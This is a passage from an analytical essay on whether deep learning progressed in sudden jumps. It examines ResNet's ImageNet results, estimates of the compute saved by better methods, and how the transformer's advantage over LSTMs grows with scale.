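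The runner-up, Oxford's VGG, had an error of 7.3% and a simpler design, with up to 19 layers of mostly 3 × 3 filters. The 19-layer version needs 19.6 billion multiplications per picture, 27 times as many as AlexNet. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reports that a single VGG network eventually reached 7.0%, compared with 7.9% for a single GoogLeNet. Two quite different designs had succeeded by adding layers, so adding more was the obvious next step.

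### Why extra layers made networks worse

Adding more layers failed at first. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers, and the 34-layer one did worse. They then added a shortcut around every pair of layers and retrained both networks. The table gives the top-1 errors.

| Layers | Plain network | With shortcuts |
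|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

In principle, the 34-layer plain network could match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. Overfitting could not explain why it did worse, because its error was also higher on the training images, throughout training. Similarly, a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The training procedure was failing to find weights that would let the deeper network match the shallower one.

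In a deep network, the correction signal that training sends back through the layers can fade before it reaches the early ones. The Microsoft team thought this an unlikely explanation. Their networks used batch normalisation, a recent Google method that keeps each layer's values in a steady range during training, and the team checked that the signals reaching the early layers were still a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not help. The team guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later work.

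The shortcut adds a block's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the list of numbers entering a block, F(x) is what the block's two layers compute from it, and y is what the block passes on. If a block should pass its input on unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero. Without the shortcut, the layers would have to learn to reproduce every number they receive. If one of those numbers is 5.0 and the ideal output is 5.2, the layers in a plain block have to produce 5.2, while those in a block with a shortcut only have to produce the remaining 0.2. ResNet is named after this remainder, or residual.

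Kaiming He and colleagues found some evidence that networks use the shortcut in this way. The layers in their ResNets generally produced smaller outputs than those in plain networks, and smaller still in deeper ResNets, so each layer changed its input only modestly.

The table's comparison is unusually clean because the shortcuts add no weights and almost no arithmetic. They sped up training at 18 layers but hardly changed the final error, while at 34 layers they cut the error by 3.5 percentage points. The team could then build much deeper networks. The next table gives top-5 errors, with predictions averaged over ten patches of each picture.

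| Network | Multiplications per picture | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, 16 layers | 15.3 billion | 9.33% |
| Plain, 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 10.02% |
| ResNet, 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 7.76% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 3.8 billion | 6.71% |
| ResNet, 101 layers | 7.6 billion | 6.05% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 11.3 billion | 5.71% |

The 50-layer network needs little more computation than the 34-layer one because it condenses its filters' outputs before the most computationally demanding step, much as GoogLeNet did. Returns diminish beyond 50 layers, where tripling the arithmetic cuts the error by one percentage point. Testing each picture at several sizes lowered the 152-layer network's error to 4.49%, and averaging the predictions of six networks gave the winning error of 3.57%.

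Even with shortcuts, adding layers did not reduce error indefinitely. On CIFAR-10, a 1,202-layer ResNet trained without difficulty, getting fewer than 0.1% of its training pictures wrong. But its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer ResNet. This time the team attributed the worse result to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 pictures to learn from.

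Researchers outside Microsoft had similar ideas. Earlier networks had used shortcuts of various kinds, and in 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber published "highway networks", in which learned gates control how much of the input skips a layer. Those networks had not shown gains from more than 100 layers. Still, two groups found closely related solutions in the same year, which suggests that someone would have solved the problem soon even without ResNet.

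### The last two winners

The 2016 winner, Trimps-Soushen, came from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. The institute's error was 26.2% in 2013, no better than that of hand-designed features, and 2.99% in 2016. According to the team's description, reproduced in umbum's blog post *ILSVRC2016 Hikvision팀과 Trimps-Soushen팀의 기법*, its method combined the predictions of several published designs, including ResNet and successors to GoogLeNet.

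By 2016, a good score no longer required a new idea. Ten teams in that year's ImageNet results beat the 3.57% error rate that had won the year before. The runner-up used ResNeXt, a design from *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Girshick and colleagues, 2016) that builds each block from parallel branches of the same shape. It lost by 0.04 percentage points, or 40 pictures in 100,000, which could easily be luck.

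The 2017 winner did have a new component. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) describes how it lets a network adjust the strength of its filters to suit each picture. The network averages each filter's output over the whole picture, and two small layers turn these averages into a weight between 0 and 1 for every filter. The network then multiplies each filter's output by its weight. For a picture full of water, it might strengthen the filters that detect fins and weaken those that detect wheels. Adding the component to a 50-layer ResNet increased the arithmetic by 0.26% and brought the accuracy close to that of the 101-layer version, which needs almost twice as much arithmetic. The winning entry had an error of 2.25%.

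### Each year's progress in halvings

The number of halvings between one winner and the next is

halvings = log₂(previous error ÷ new error)

so a fall from 20% to 10% counts as one, and so does a fall from 4% to 2%. The errors come from Russakovsky and colleagues for the years to 2014 and from the later winners' own results, which agree with the rounded figures in ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017).

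| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.49 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 5.0 | 0.81 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.90 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 2017 | Squeeze-and-excitation | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.41 |

From 2012 to 2015 the error halved 0.71 times a year on average, more than five times the earlier rate of 0.13. If AlexNet had been only a one-time jump, progress would have returned to the earlier rate, and the 2015 winner would have had an error of about 12.6%, more than three times the actual figure.

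The single interval from 2010 to 2011 is weak evidence for the rate of progress before AlexNet, but the entries without neural networks support that rate. Their best error fell by 0.11 halvings a year from 2010 to 2013, roughly the same pace, while convolutional networks improved much faster, so the acceleration coincided with the change of method.

ResNet fits the 2012–2014 trend well. Error halved 0.65 times a year over that period and 0.90 times between 2014 and ResNet's 2015 result, so ResNet came about 0.4 years early (0.90 ÷ 0.65 − 1). It came 0.4 years late if progress is measured by raw error, and 1.9 years early if it is measured by pictures per mistake. AlexNet came 4.1 years early measured by halvings, 2.9 by raw error and 5.7 by pictures per mistake.

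Which step was the largest depends on the scale. Error fell by the most percentage points in 2012, by a wide margin. The number of pictures per mistake rose the most in 2015, from 15 to 28, whereas AlexNet had raised it from 3.9 to 6.1. But on all three scales, average progress from 2012 to 2015 was faster than in 2011.

The pattern also appears in single networks, so averaging several networks does not explain it. The single-network error was 18.2% for AlexNet, 12.5% for Clarifai, 7.9% for GoogLeNet and 4.49% for ResNet. It fell by 0.54, 0.66 and 0.82 halvings in successive years, a little more each year.

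Yearly contest results also make progress look more abrupt than it was. A table in *Deep Image* (2015) dates two results to February 2015: 4.94% from Microsoft and 4.82% from a Google team that had just developed batch normalisation. So 0.47 of the 0.90 halvings credited to 2015 happened months before ResNet appeared, and the contest results combine two moderate steps into one large one.

### Drawing the box

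The contest also had a localisation task, in which a program had to name an object and draw a box around it. On this task, ResNet's year looks much more like a jump. The winning error fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 25.3% in 2014, an average of a quarter of a halving per year. In 2015 Microsoft's ResNet team cut it to 9%, which is 1.5 halvings in one year.

That puts the 2015 result about five years ahead of trend on the logarithmic scale, further ahead than AlexNet was in naming objects. The result is about two years ahead on the raw scale and about twelve on the reciprocal scale, and only the last exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But the trend is weakly supported, because it covers four contests and only two teams entered the first.

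*A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018) links the improvement in localisation and detection to residual networks. There is good evidence for this in detection, where a program must find every object in a picture. When He and colleagues replaced VGG with a 101-layer ResNet in an otherwise unchanged detection program, its score on COCO, a newer collection of everyday scenes, rose from 21.2% to 27.2%.

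But a better network was not enough to draw good boxes. In 2016 the team Faceall-BUPT named objects with an error of 4.6%, well below GoogLeNet's, yet its localisation error was 32%, worse than the 2014 winner's. The way a program searches for the box clearly mattered a great deal. Localisation had also attracted less effort than naming objects, so a strong team may have had more easy gains to make in one year.

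### Human accuracy and wrong labels

The human error rate of about 5% on ImageNet, which many accounts say ResNet beat, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had a volunteer practise on 500 pictures and then label 1,500 test pictures at about one a minute. The volunteer's error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. A second person practised on 100 pictures, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong.

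People without training do worse still. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports errors of 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%, for five people who tried the task with no time limit. Almost all of the improvement from the 2011 winner to the 2013 winner falls within this range. AlexNet passed the median untrained person, and ResNet passed the practised person three years later.

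The volunteer's 5.1% error rate was measured on 1,500 pictures, so it is uncertain by about 1.1 points either way. The two results of February 2015, 4.94% and 4.82%, are too close to it to count as better, while ResNet's 3.57% is probably a real improvement. But the task is strange, in that some 37% of the volunteer's mistakes were confusions between similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not knowing or forgetting that a category existed. GoogLeNet rarely confused similar categories, but it did poorly on objects that were small or thin in the picture, which the volunteer never missed, and on photographs with colour filters.

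Some mistakes were unavoidable. About 5 of the 1,500 pictures had a wrong label. Others showed many objects, often more than five, with little to indicate which one the label meant. GoogLeNet failed on 24 of these and the volunteer on 12. Adding the 5 wrong labels gives a minimum error of roughly 1.1% based on the volunteer's results, or 1.9% based on GoogLeNet's. A winner with an error of 2.25% may have had little room left to improve.

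This affects whether progress slowed after 2015. The next table subtracts an assumed floor from every winning error and recalculates the halvings per year.

| Unavoidable error | 2012 to 2015 | 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1.1% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 1.9% | 0.96 | 1.13 |

Progress slowed by half if we assume no floor on error, but did not slow if we assume the higher floor. The sample is too small to show which assumption is right, so the contest's last two years are weak evidence about the pace of research. ResNet is less than a year ahead of trend under any of these assumptions.

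The organisers ended the competition after 2017. The announcement of that year's workshop, ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017), described the 2017 competition as the last and turned to unanswered questions in the field.

### How much came from better methods

The training images for the classification task did not change after 2012, so the winners up to ResNet must have improved through better methods, more compute or both. For object detection, where the training set did grow, Russakovsky and colleagues separate the effect of better methods from that of more data. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 program scored 22.6%. Retraining it on the larger 2014 set raised the score to 26.3%, and the team's improved 2014 method raised it to 32.0%, so better methods contributed more than the extra images.

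Nobody ran such a comparison for every winning network, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the split statistically. They collected the top-1 accuracy, training compute and number of training pictures for 124 models and fitted

P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the accuracy. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, and σ turns each into a number between 0 and 1. Because the model multiplies the two, a network with plenty of compute and too few pictures still does badly. With the fitted values,

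C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(pictures)

Compute and the number of pictures are given as multiples of what AlexNet used. The year terms represent better methods, since they raise accuracy over time even if compute and data stay the same. For AlexNet, every term but the first is zero, so the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. A single AlexNet network actually scored 59.3%.

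A ResNet with 50 layers makes a good example. From its size and the length of its training, it used up to about 7.5 times AlexNet's compute. Applying the formula step by step gives these accuracies:

| Methods of | AlexNet's compute | 7.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60.7% | 65.8% |
| 2015 | 68.8% | 72.7% |

Better methods add 8.1 points if they come before the extra compute and 6.9 if they come after it. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, attributes 7.5 of the 12 points, or 62%, to methods and the other 38% to compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's published split for this pair is 65% methods and 35% compute.

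Their estimates for other pairs show how the balance shifted:

| From AlexNet to | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 65% | 35% | none |
| ResNeXt, 101 layers | 71% | 29% | none |
| BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ViT-H/14, a vision transformer | 44% | 44% | 12% |

The data column is zero in the first two rows because those networks trained on the same 1.2 million images as AlexNet, so the zeros don't show that data was unimportant. BiT-L and ViT-H/14 trained on far more images.

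### Two estimates of the compute saved

Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model also implies that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. Hernandez and Brown, who measured a 44-fold saving between 2012 and 2019, put the halving time at 16 months. Halving every nine months would give about a 650-fold saving over those seven years. But Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% range runs from 4 to 25 months, and halving every 25 months would give only about a tenfold saving, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

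They also measured different things. Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known networks to match AlexNet's accuracy, a low target by 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the halving time shrinks from 7.7 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy to less than one month for 88%. An old method may need a huge amount of compute to reach a high target, if it can reach it at all, so a high target makes the new method look much better.

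Small training choices also affected the measured saving. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient.

The compute needed halved every 16 months on average, but the gains were uneven. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet in 2014, and no network that Hernandez and Brown tested beat it for about three years. In 2017, two networks designed to run with little compute, MobileNet and ShuffleNet, raised the saving to 11-fold and then 21-fold, about five times GoogLeNet's.

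ResNet won the contest but never held this efficiency record. It was larger than necessary to match AlexNet's accuracy, and scaling down a 50-layer ResNet made it 2.1 times as efficient at that level. But ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both used ResNet's shortcuts, and EfficientNet reached the 44-fold saving in 2019, so a method can contribute to a large efficiency gain years after it first appears.

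### Why neither estimate can identify a jump

Both studies start from AlexNet, so neither shows how much of the 2012 jump came from methods, compute or data. Hernandez and Brown believe that AlexNet greatly reduced the compute needed for its level of accuracy, but they did not try to measure the reduction. Measuring it would be hard because more compute would have done little for hand-designed features, so the answer might be astronomically large and have no practical meaning. They suspect that compute requirements often fall more when a new ability first appears than during later improvements. If so, the 44-fold figure understates progress in image recognition.

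An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite, compares methods from before and after 2012. Karpathy took LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques, including ReLU and dropout, without adding compute or data. The error fell by more than half. This shows that the newer methods helped even at a tiny scale, but reading digits is much easier than classifying ImageNet photographs.

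Erdil and Besiroglu's model also assumes that methods improve at a constant rate. They had too few early image classifiers to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that the real pace was constant. Even if every improvement between 2012 and 2017 had arrived in a single month, the model would have shown gradual improvement.

The formula predicts that ResNet would improve on AlexNet by 12 points, but the actual gain was about 18, from 59.3% to 77.2%. The extra six points could mean that ResNet was a real step forward or that the model fits the early years poorly. In either case, the model treats them as noise.

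## Transformers: the gain in 2017 and how it grew with compute

The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, raised the record for English-to-German translation by two points, probably no more than two years of progress. But its advantage over older networks grows with scale. In small experiments, a transformer can match an LSTM, the kind of network that led language modelling before 2017, with about an eighth of the compute. At the scale of 2023's models, it would need only about 1/350 of the compute, according to an estimate that extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

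### How attention works

An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory, so it retains information about the first word only if every later update preserves it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped word-by-word reading and relied on attention, a calculation that links every word directly to every other.

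Suppose a program is translating "The lamp broke when it fell off the table" into German. "Lamp" is feminine in German and "table" is masculine, so "it" should become *sie* if it means the lamp and *er* if it means the table. Attention lets the program combine "it" with the right noun in five steps:

1. The program represents each word as a list of 512 numbers.
2. Learned weights turn each list into three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query for "it" describes the kind of word that would settle its meaning, the key for "lamp" describes what kind of word "lamp" is, and the value for "lamp" holds the information to pass on.
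3. The program multiplies the query for "it" by the key of each word, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means a good match. It divides each total by √64 = 8, because queries and keys have 64 numbers each.
4. Softmax, the formula that AlexNet uses in its last layer, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.
5. The output for "it" is the average of all the words' values, using those weights.

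In symbols,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a key. If "lamp" scores 3, "table" scores 1 and the other seven words score 0, "lamp" gets a weight of 67%, "table" 9%, and the others about 3% each. Without the division by 8, the scores would be 24, 8 and 0, and "lamp" would take practically all the weight. Softmax is almost flat there, so training would hardly change the weights behind it, much as it stalls where the tanh curve levels off.

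Each layer runs eight such calculations side by side, with different learned weights, so one can link pronouns to nouns while another links verbs to their subjects. A small two-layer network with ReLUs then processes each word separately. A weighted average doesn't depend on word order, so before the first layer the program adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's numbers to mark its position. The network has six layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation. It also uses dropout and adds shortcuts around every step, which ResNet introduced in image recognition two years earlier.

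### Why dropping word-by-word processing suits GPUs

A GPU is fast only when it has many calculations to do at once. An LSTM must finish the ninth word of a sentence before starting the tenth, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 steps in sequence. Training on many sentences at once keeps the GPU busier, but memory limits how many fit, especially when they are long. A transformer computes the queries, keys and values of all 50 words together and compares the words with one another in one large matrix multiplication.

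During training, the network can also predict all the words of the translation at once, because the correct translation is already known. A mask sets the weight of every later word to zero so that the network can't copy the answer. When the trained network translates a new sentence, it still has to write one word at a time.

Attention also needs less arithmetic for sentences of ordinary length. For n words with d numbers each, a recurrent layer such as an LSTM's takes roughly n × d² multiplications, and an attention layer takes roughly n² × d. With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, the recurrent layer takes 13.1 million multiplications and the attention layer 1.3 million. The counts are equal at 512 words, and at 5,000 words attention takes about ten times as many as the recurrent layer, which is why long documents became a problem for transformers.

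Attention was in use before 2017. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, added it to recurrent networks and gained 5.0 BLEU points over similar systems without it. Other groups had replaced recurrence with convolution, which also processes all words in parallel but needs several layers to connect distant ones. As with AlexNet, most of the parts were already available. The Transformer's new result came from combining them and leaving out recurrence and convolution.

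### The 2017 translation scores

Researchers score translation programs with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a program's translation shares with a human translation. The table gives the results Vaswani and colleagues list for the 2014 test sentences, along with training compute in operations. An averaged entry combines several networks, as AlexNet's contest entry did.

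| System | German BLEU | Compute | French BLEU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system (GNMT) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional system (ConvS2S) | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT, averaged | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S, averaged | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
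| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big transformer beat the previous best by 2.0 BLEU points in English-to-German translation and 0.5 in English-to-French. It trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, using about 50 times as much compute as AlexNet.

These scores cover too short a period to give a trend, so the discontinuity formula can't be applied properly, but a rough check is possible. A two-point gain would equal ten years of progress only if the German record had been rising by 0.2 points a year or less. In 2015 Luong and colleagues raised the record on that year's test by 1.0 point with a single paper. If a point a year was typical, the transformer's gain equaled about two years of progress in German and six months in French, minus the few weeks since the convolutional system. Even if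 the true pace was half or twice that, the gain would not be close to ten years of progress.

### How much compute the transformer saved

The saving in compute was more striking than the gain in points, but its size depends heavily on the comparison. The first two rows of the next table use the lowest-compute transformer that beat the older system, which was the base version in German and the big one in French. These rows show minimum savings because the transformer also scored higher. The third row estimates the compute the convolutional system would have needed to match the big transformer, assuming that each doubling of the number of networks averaged kept adding the same number of points.

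| Compared with | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single network | at least 6-fold | at least 5-fold |
| Best earlier averaged entry | at least 23-fold | at least 52-fold |
| Averaged entry, extended to the transformer's score | about 115-fold | about 190-fold |

Averaging uses compute inefficiently, so the last two rows overstate the transformer's advantage. In a 2021 online debate about how suddenly AI might advance, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects mostly gradual progress, first read the results as a saving of around 100-fold in German and 10-fold in French. He said this surprised him and counted against his view. A commenter then recalculated the saving in several ways and got answers ranging from none to more than 300-fold. The comparison with single networks is the fairest of the three. It gives a five- or sixfold saving, equivalent to a little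 over a year of growth in training compute, which is still large for one paper.

### Penn Treebank shows no break

Another participant in the 2021 debate argued that transformers made little visible difference to text prediction, citing results on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that researchers have long used to test language models. The usual score is perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to pick from 50 equally likely words.

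On this test, progress was roughly smooth from at least 2014 and continued at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models appeared. The participant conceded that progress might have been faster after 2017 in a way the data could not show, because the main collection of results began only around 2013. An older set of results suggested that improvement was gradual before then too.

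Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected to this use of the benchmark in reply to a similar argument about the language model GPT-3. Gwern argued that nobody cares about perplexity for its own sake, and that a small improvement in it can separate a useless model from a useful one. Gwern also argued that a smooth trend continues only because new methods keep replacing ones that have levelled off. The example given was ImageNet, where the trend continued but support vector machines did not go on to solve the problem.

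The second objection is right about causes, since the line through ImageNet's later scores doesn't show what would have happened without convolutional networks. But it doesn't refute the original claim that extending the Penn Treebank line in 2016 would have given a good forecast for 2018. The first objection matters more to people who want to predict what models will be able to do. The benchmark's defenders answered it only partly, by citing a Google study in which human ratings of chatbots improved steadily as perplexity fell.

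Another weakness of Penn Treebank as a test of transformers is that its training text is only about a million words long, so a network trained on it alone has to stay small. If the transformer's advantage appears mainly in large networks, results on Penn Treebank would understate it.

### Would LSTMs have kept improving?

In the same debate, Christiano said he would not count the move from LSTMs to transformers as a sudden jump, because the effect was not that big. A commenter replied that hardly anyone had built an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and that a graph from OpenAI showed why. As networks grew, the LSTMs' loss flattened while the transformers' kept falling. The commenter argued that without transformers, companies would have spent millions on a large recurrent network, found it disappointing, and stopped, leaving the field at a plateau.

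Christiano answered that the size of the jump depends on where the curves separate. If the old method stops improving at roughly the scale researchers already use, they will notice and look for something else, and the new method will start out only moderately better. An abrupt change would require the old method to fail at a much smaller scale than the one in use, for example at 10²⁵ operations when researchers were already using 10³⁰. He also doubted that anyone could know what would have happened without the transformer, since LSTMs with attention were already popular. He described the transformer's history as "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention".

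Christiano has the better case on that last point. Several groups were removing recurrence in 2017, and something similar would probably have appeared soon afterwards without this particular paper. But the commenter was right that the slope of the curves matters more than the gap at any one size, though the evidence on those slopes was thin in 2021. The commenter cited a study of speech models in which transformers were about twice as efficient as LSTMs in the range tested and improved slightly faster with compute, and admitted that this was not very impressive.

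### Small changes and their combined effect

Gundlach and colleagues later measured the slopes for text directly, but first they tested whether many small improvements could explain the progress in language models. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and current design choices, replaced one part at a time with an alternative, and recorded how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and their target of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, which is poor enough that even the weakest version could reach it.

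| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way of marking word positions (rotary) | 1.44-fold |
| A newer non-linear function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17-fold |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05-fold |

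Even these modest savings overlap. When the team reversed four changes together to imitate a 2017 transformer, the individual savings multiplied to 3.55-fold, but the measured difference was only 1.33-fold. The full gain over an LSTM was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplication. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may work much worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer fit it. Testing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed.

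The team then added estimates from other studies for changes it had not tested. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, might cut the compute needed by another factor of 2, better training text by up to 3, and better ways of splitting text into pieces by about 1.6. This brings the total to only about 76-fold, while an earlier statistical study had implied around 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Small improvements could not account for a gap of nearly 300-fold.

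### How the gain grows with compute

For the main experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each type of network they took the best loss reached at each level of compute and fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The last column of the table, calculated from α, shows how much of the avoidable loss disappears when compute rises tenfold.

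| Network | A | α | Avoidable loss removed by 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| Transformer, modern | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the refinements made after 2017 save a roughly constant share of compute. The LSTM improves more slowly, which makes the transformer's advantage a scale-dependent gain. Setting the curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer equal shows how it grows:

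f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

The transformer's gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. To reach a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a lower loss of 4.4, which is a perplexity of about 80, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolating the curves to the compute that notable models used in 2017 gives about 77 times less.

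These figures count operations, not time, so they leave out the advantage that first motivated the transformer's design. A transformer will usually finish sooner on GPUs than an LSTM that needs the same number of operations, because it can do more of them in parallel.

### From small experiments to the models of 2023

Two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. At the compute of 2023's notable models, 1.3 × 10²² operations, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs:

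- **Switching from LSTMs to transformers:** 352-fold.
- **Dividing compute better between network size and training text:** 3.7-fold. Advice from OpenAI in 2020 had led developers to build networks that were too large for the amount of text they trained on, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022. The mistake costs more as compute grows.
- **Everything else they counted:** about 2.6-fold.

The first two together give about 1,300-fold, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. The transformer alone accounts for 72%.

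The 2023 figure extends the curves to about 65,000 times the compute used to train the team's largest transformer. That model had half as many parameters as AlexNet and took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, judging by its size and the amount of text. Small errors in the slopes change the estimate a lot over such a long extrapolation. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves still matching the data at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes would supply most of the gain in all these cases.

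The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. They used a plain LSTM without attention, whereas the best recurrent translation systems of 2016 had it. The 77-fold figure therefore combines the effects of adding attention and removing recurrence, and only removing recurrence was new in 2017. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 word pieces, so the transformer could benefit little from linking distant words.

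The finding that the gain grows with scale is fairly well supported, since the curves fit the data closely and the speech study also provides evidence for it. The 2023 figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Steady progress, or one change that keeps paying?

The 22,000-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 using published scores on Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles. Their method resembles the one Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image recognition. They assume that each year of better methods has the same effect as enlarging the network and its training text by fixed percentages, and they find the percentages that best fit the scores. They estimate that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% range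 of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Like Erdil and Besiroglu's model, this one assumes a constant rate, so it could not reveal a jump in 2017. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the benefit of scale itself changes over time or differs between designs. Those versions explained 88 to 91% of the variation in held-out scores, compared with about 91% for the preferred version. The published scores are therefore not enough to tell whether methods improved steadily or a few changes became more valuable as compute grew.

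*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how the second case can look like the first. Suppose everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and never improves the method again. The transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018. A study that compares models with the old baseline will find an extra tenfold improvement in methods over those seven years, or almost 40% a year, even though the method has not changed since 2018.

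The choice of baseline matters just as much in Gundlach and colleagues' own calculations. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Byrnes, who stresses that he is not an expert on training language models, guesses that improvements to the core method since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold gain, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, around 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold drop could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better methods, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the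 chips and 8-fold from better training text. He chose these factors to match the total, so the breakdown shows only that his account is possible.

A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that Byrnes's estimate is too low. Muon, a newer training method, by itself roughly halves the compute needed. DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models used about a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families to reach the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Nothing in Gopher's published description clearly explains this efficiency. Muon suggests that Byrnes has left things out. The Gopher comparison is harder to use as evidence of progress, because the older models were the more efficient ones and the difference may come from their training text.

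The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues deserve more weight on whether there was a jump in 2017 than the statistical study by Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs directly, while Ho and colleagues had to infer the effect of methods from models that differed in many ways at once. But their estimates of the transformer's own effect are close. Gundlach and colleagues find a 77-fold gain for 2017 and report that Ho and colleagues attribute a gain of about 60-fold to the transformer.

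### How the size of the jump depends on where one measures it

The next table converts the transformer's gain over the LSTM into years of growth in training compute, at 4.1-fold a year.

| Where the gain is measured | Gain | Years of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
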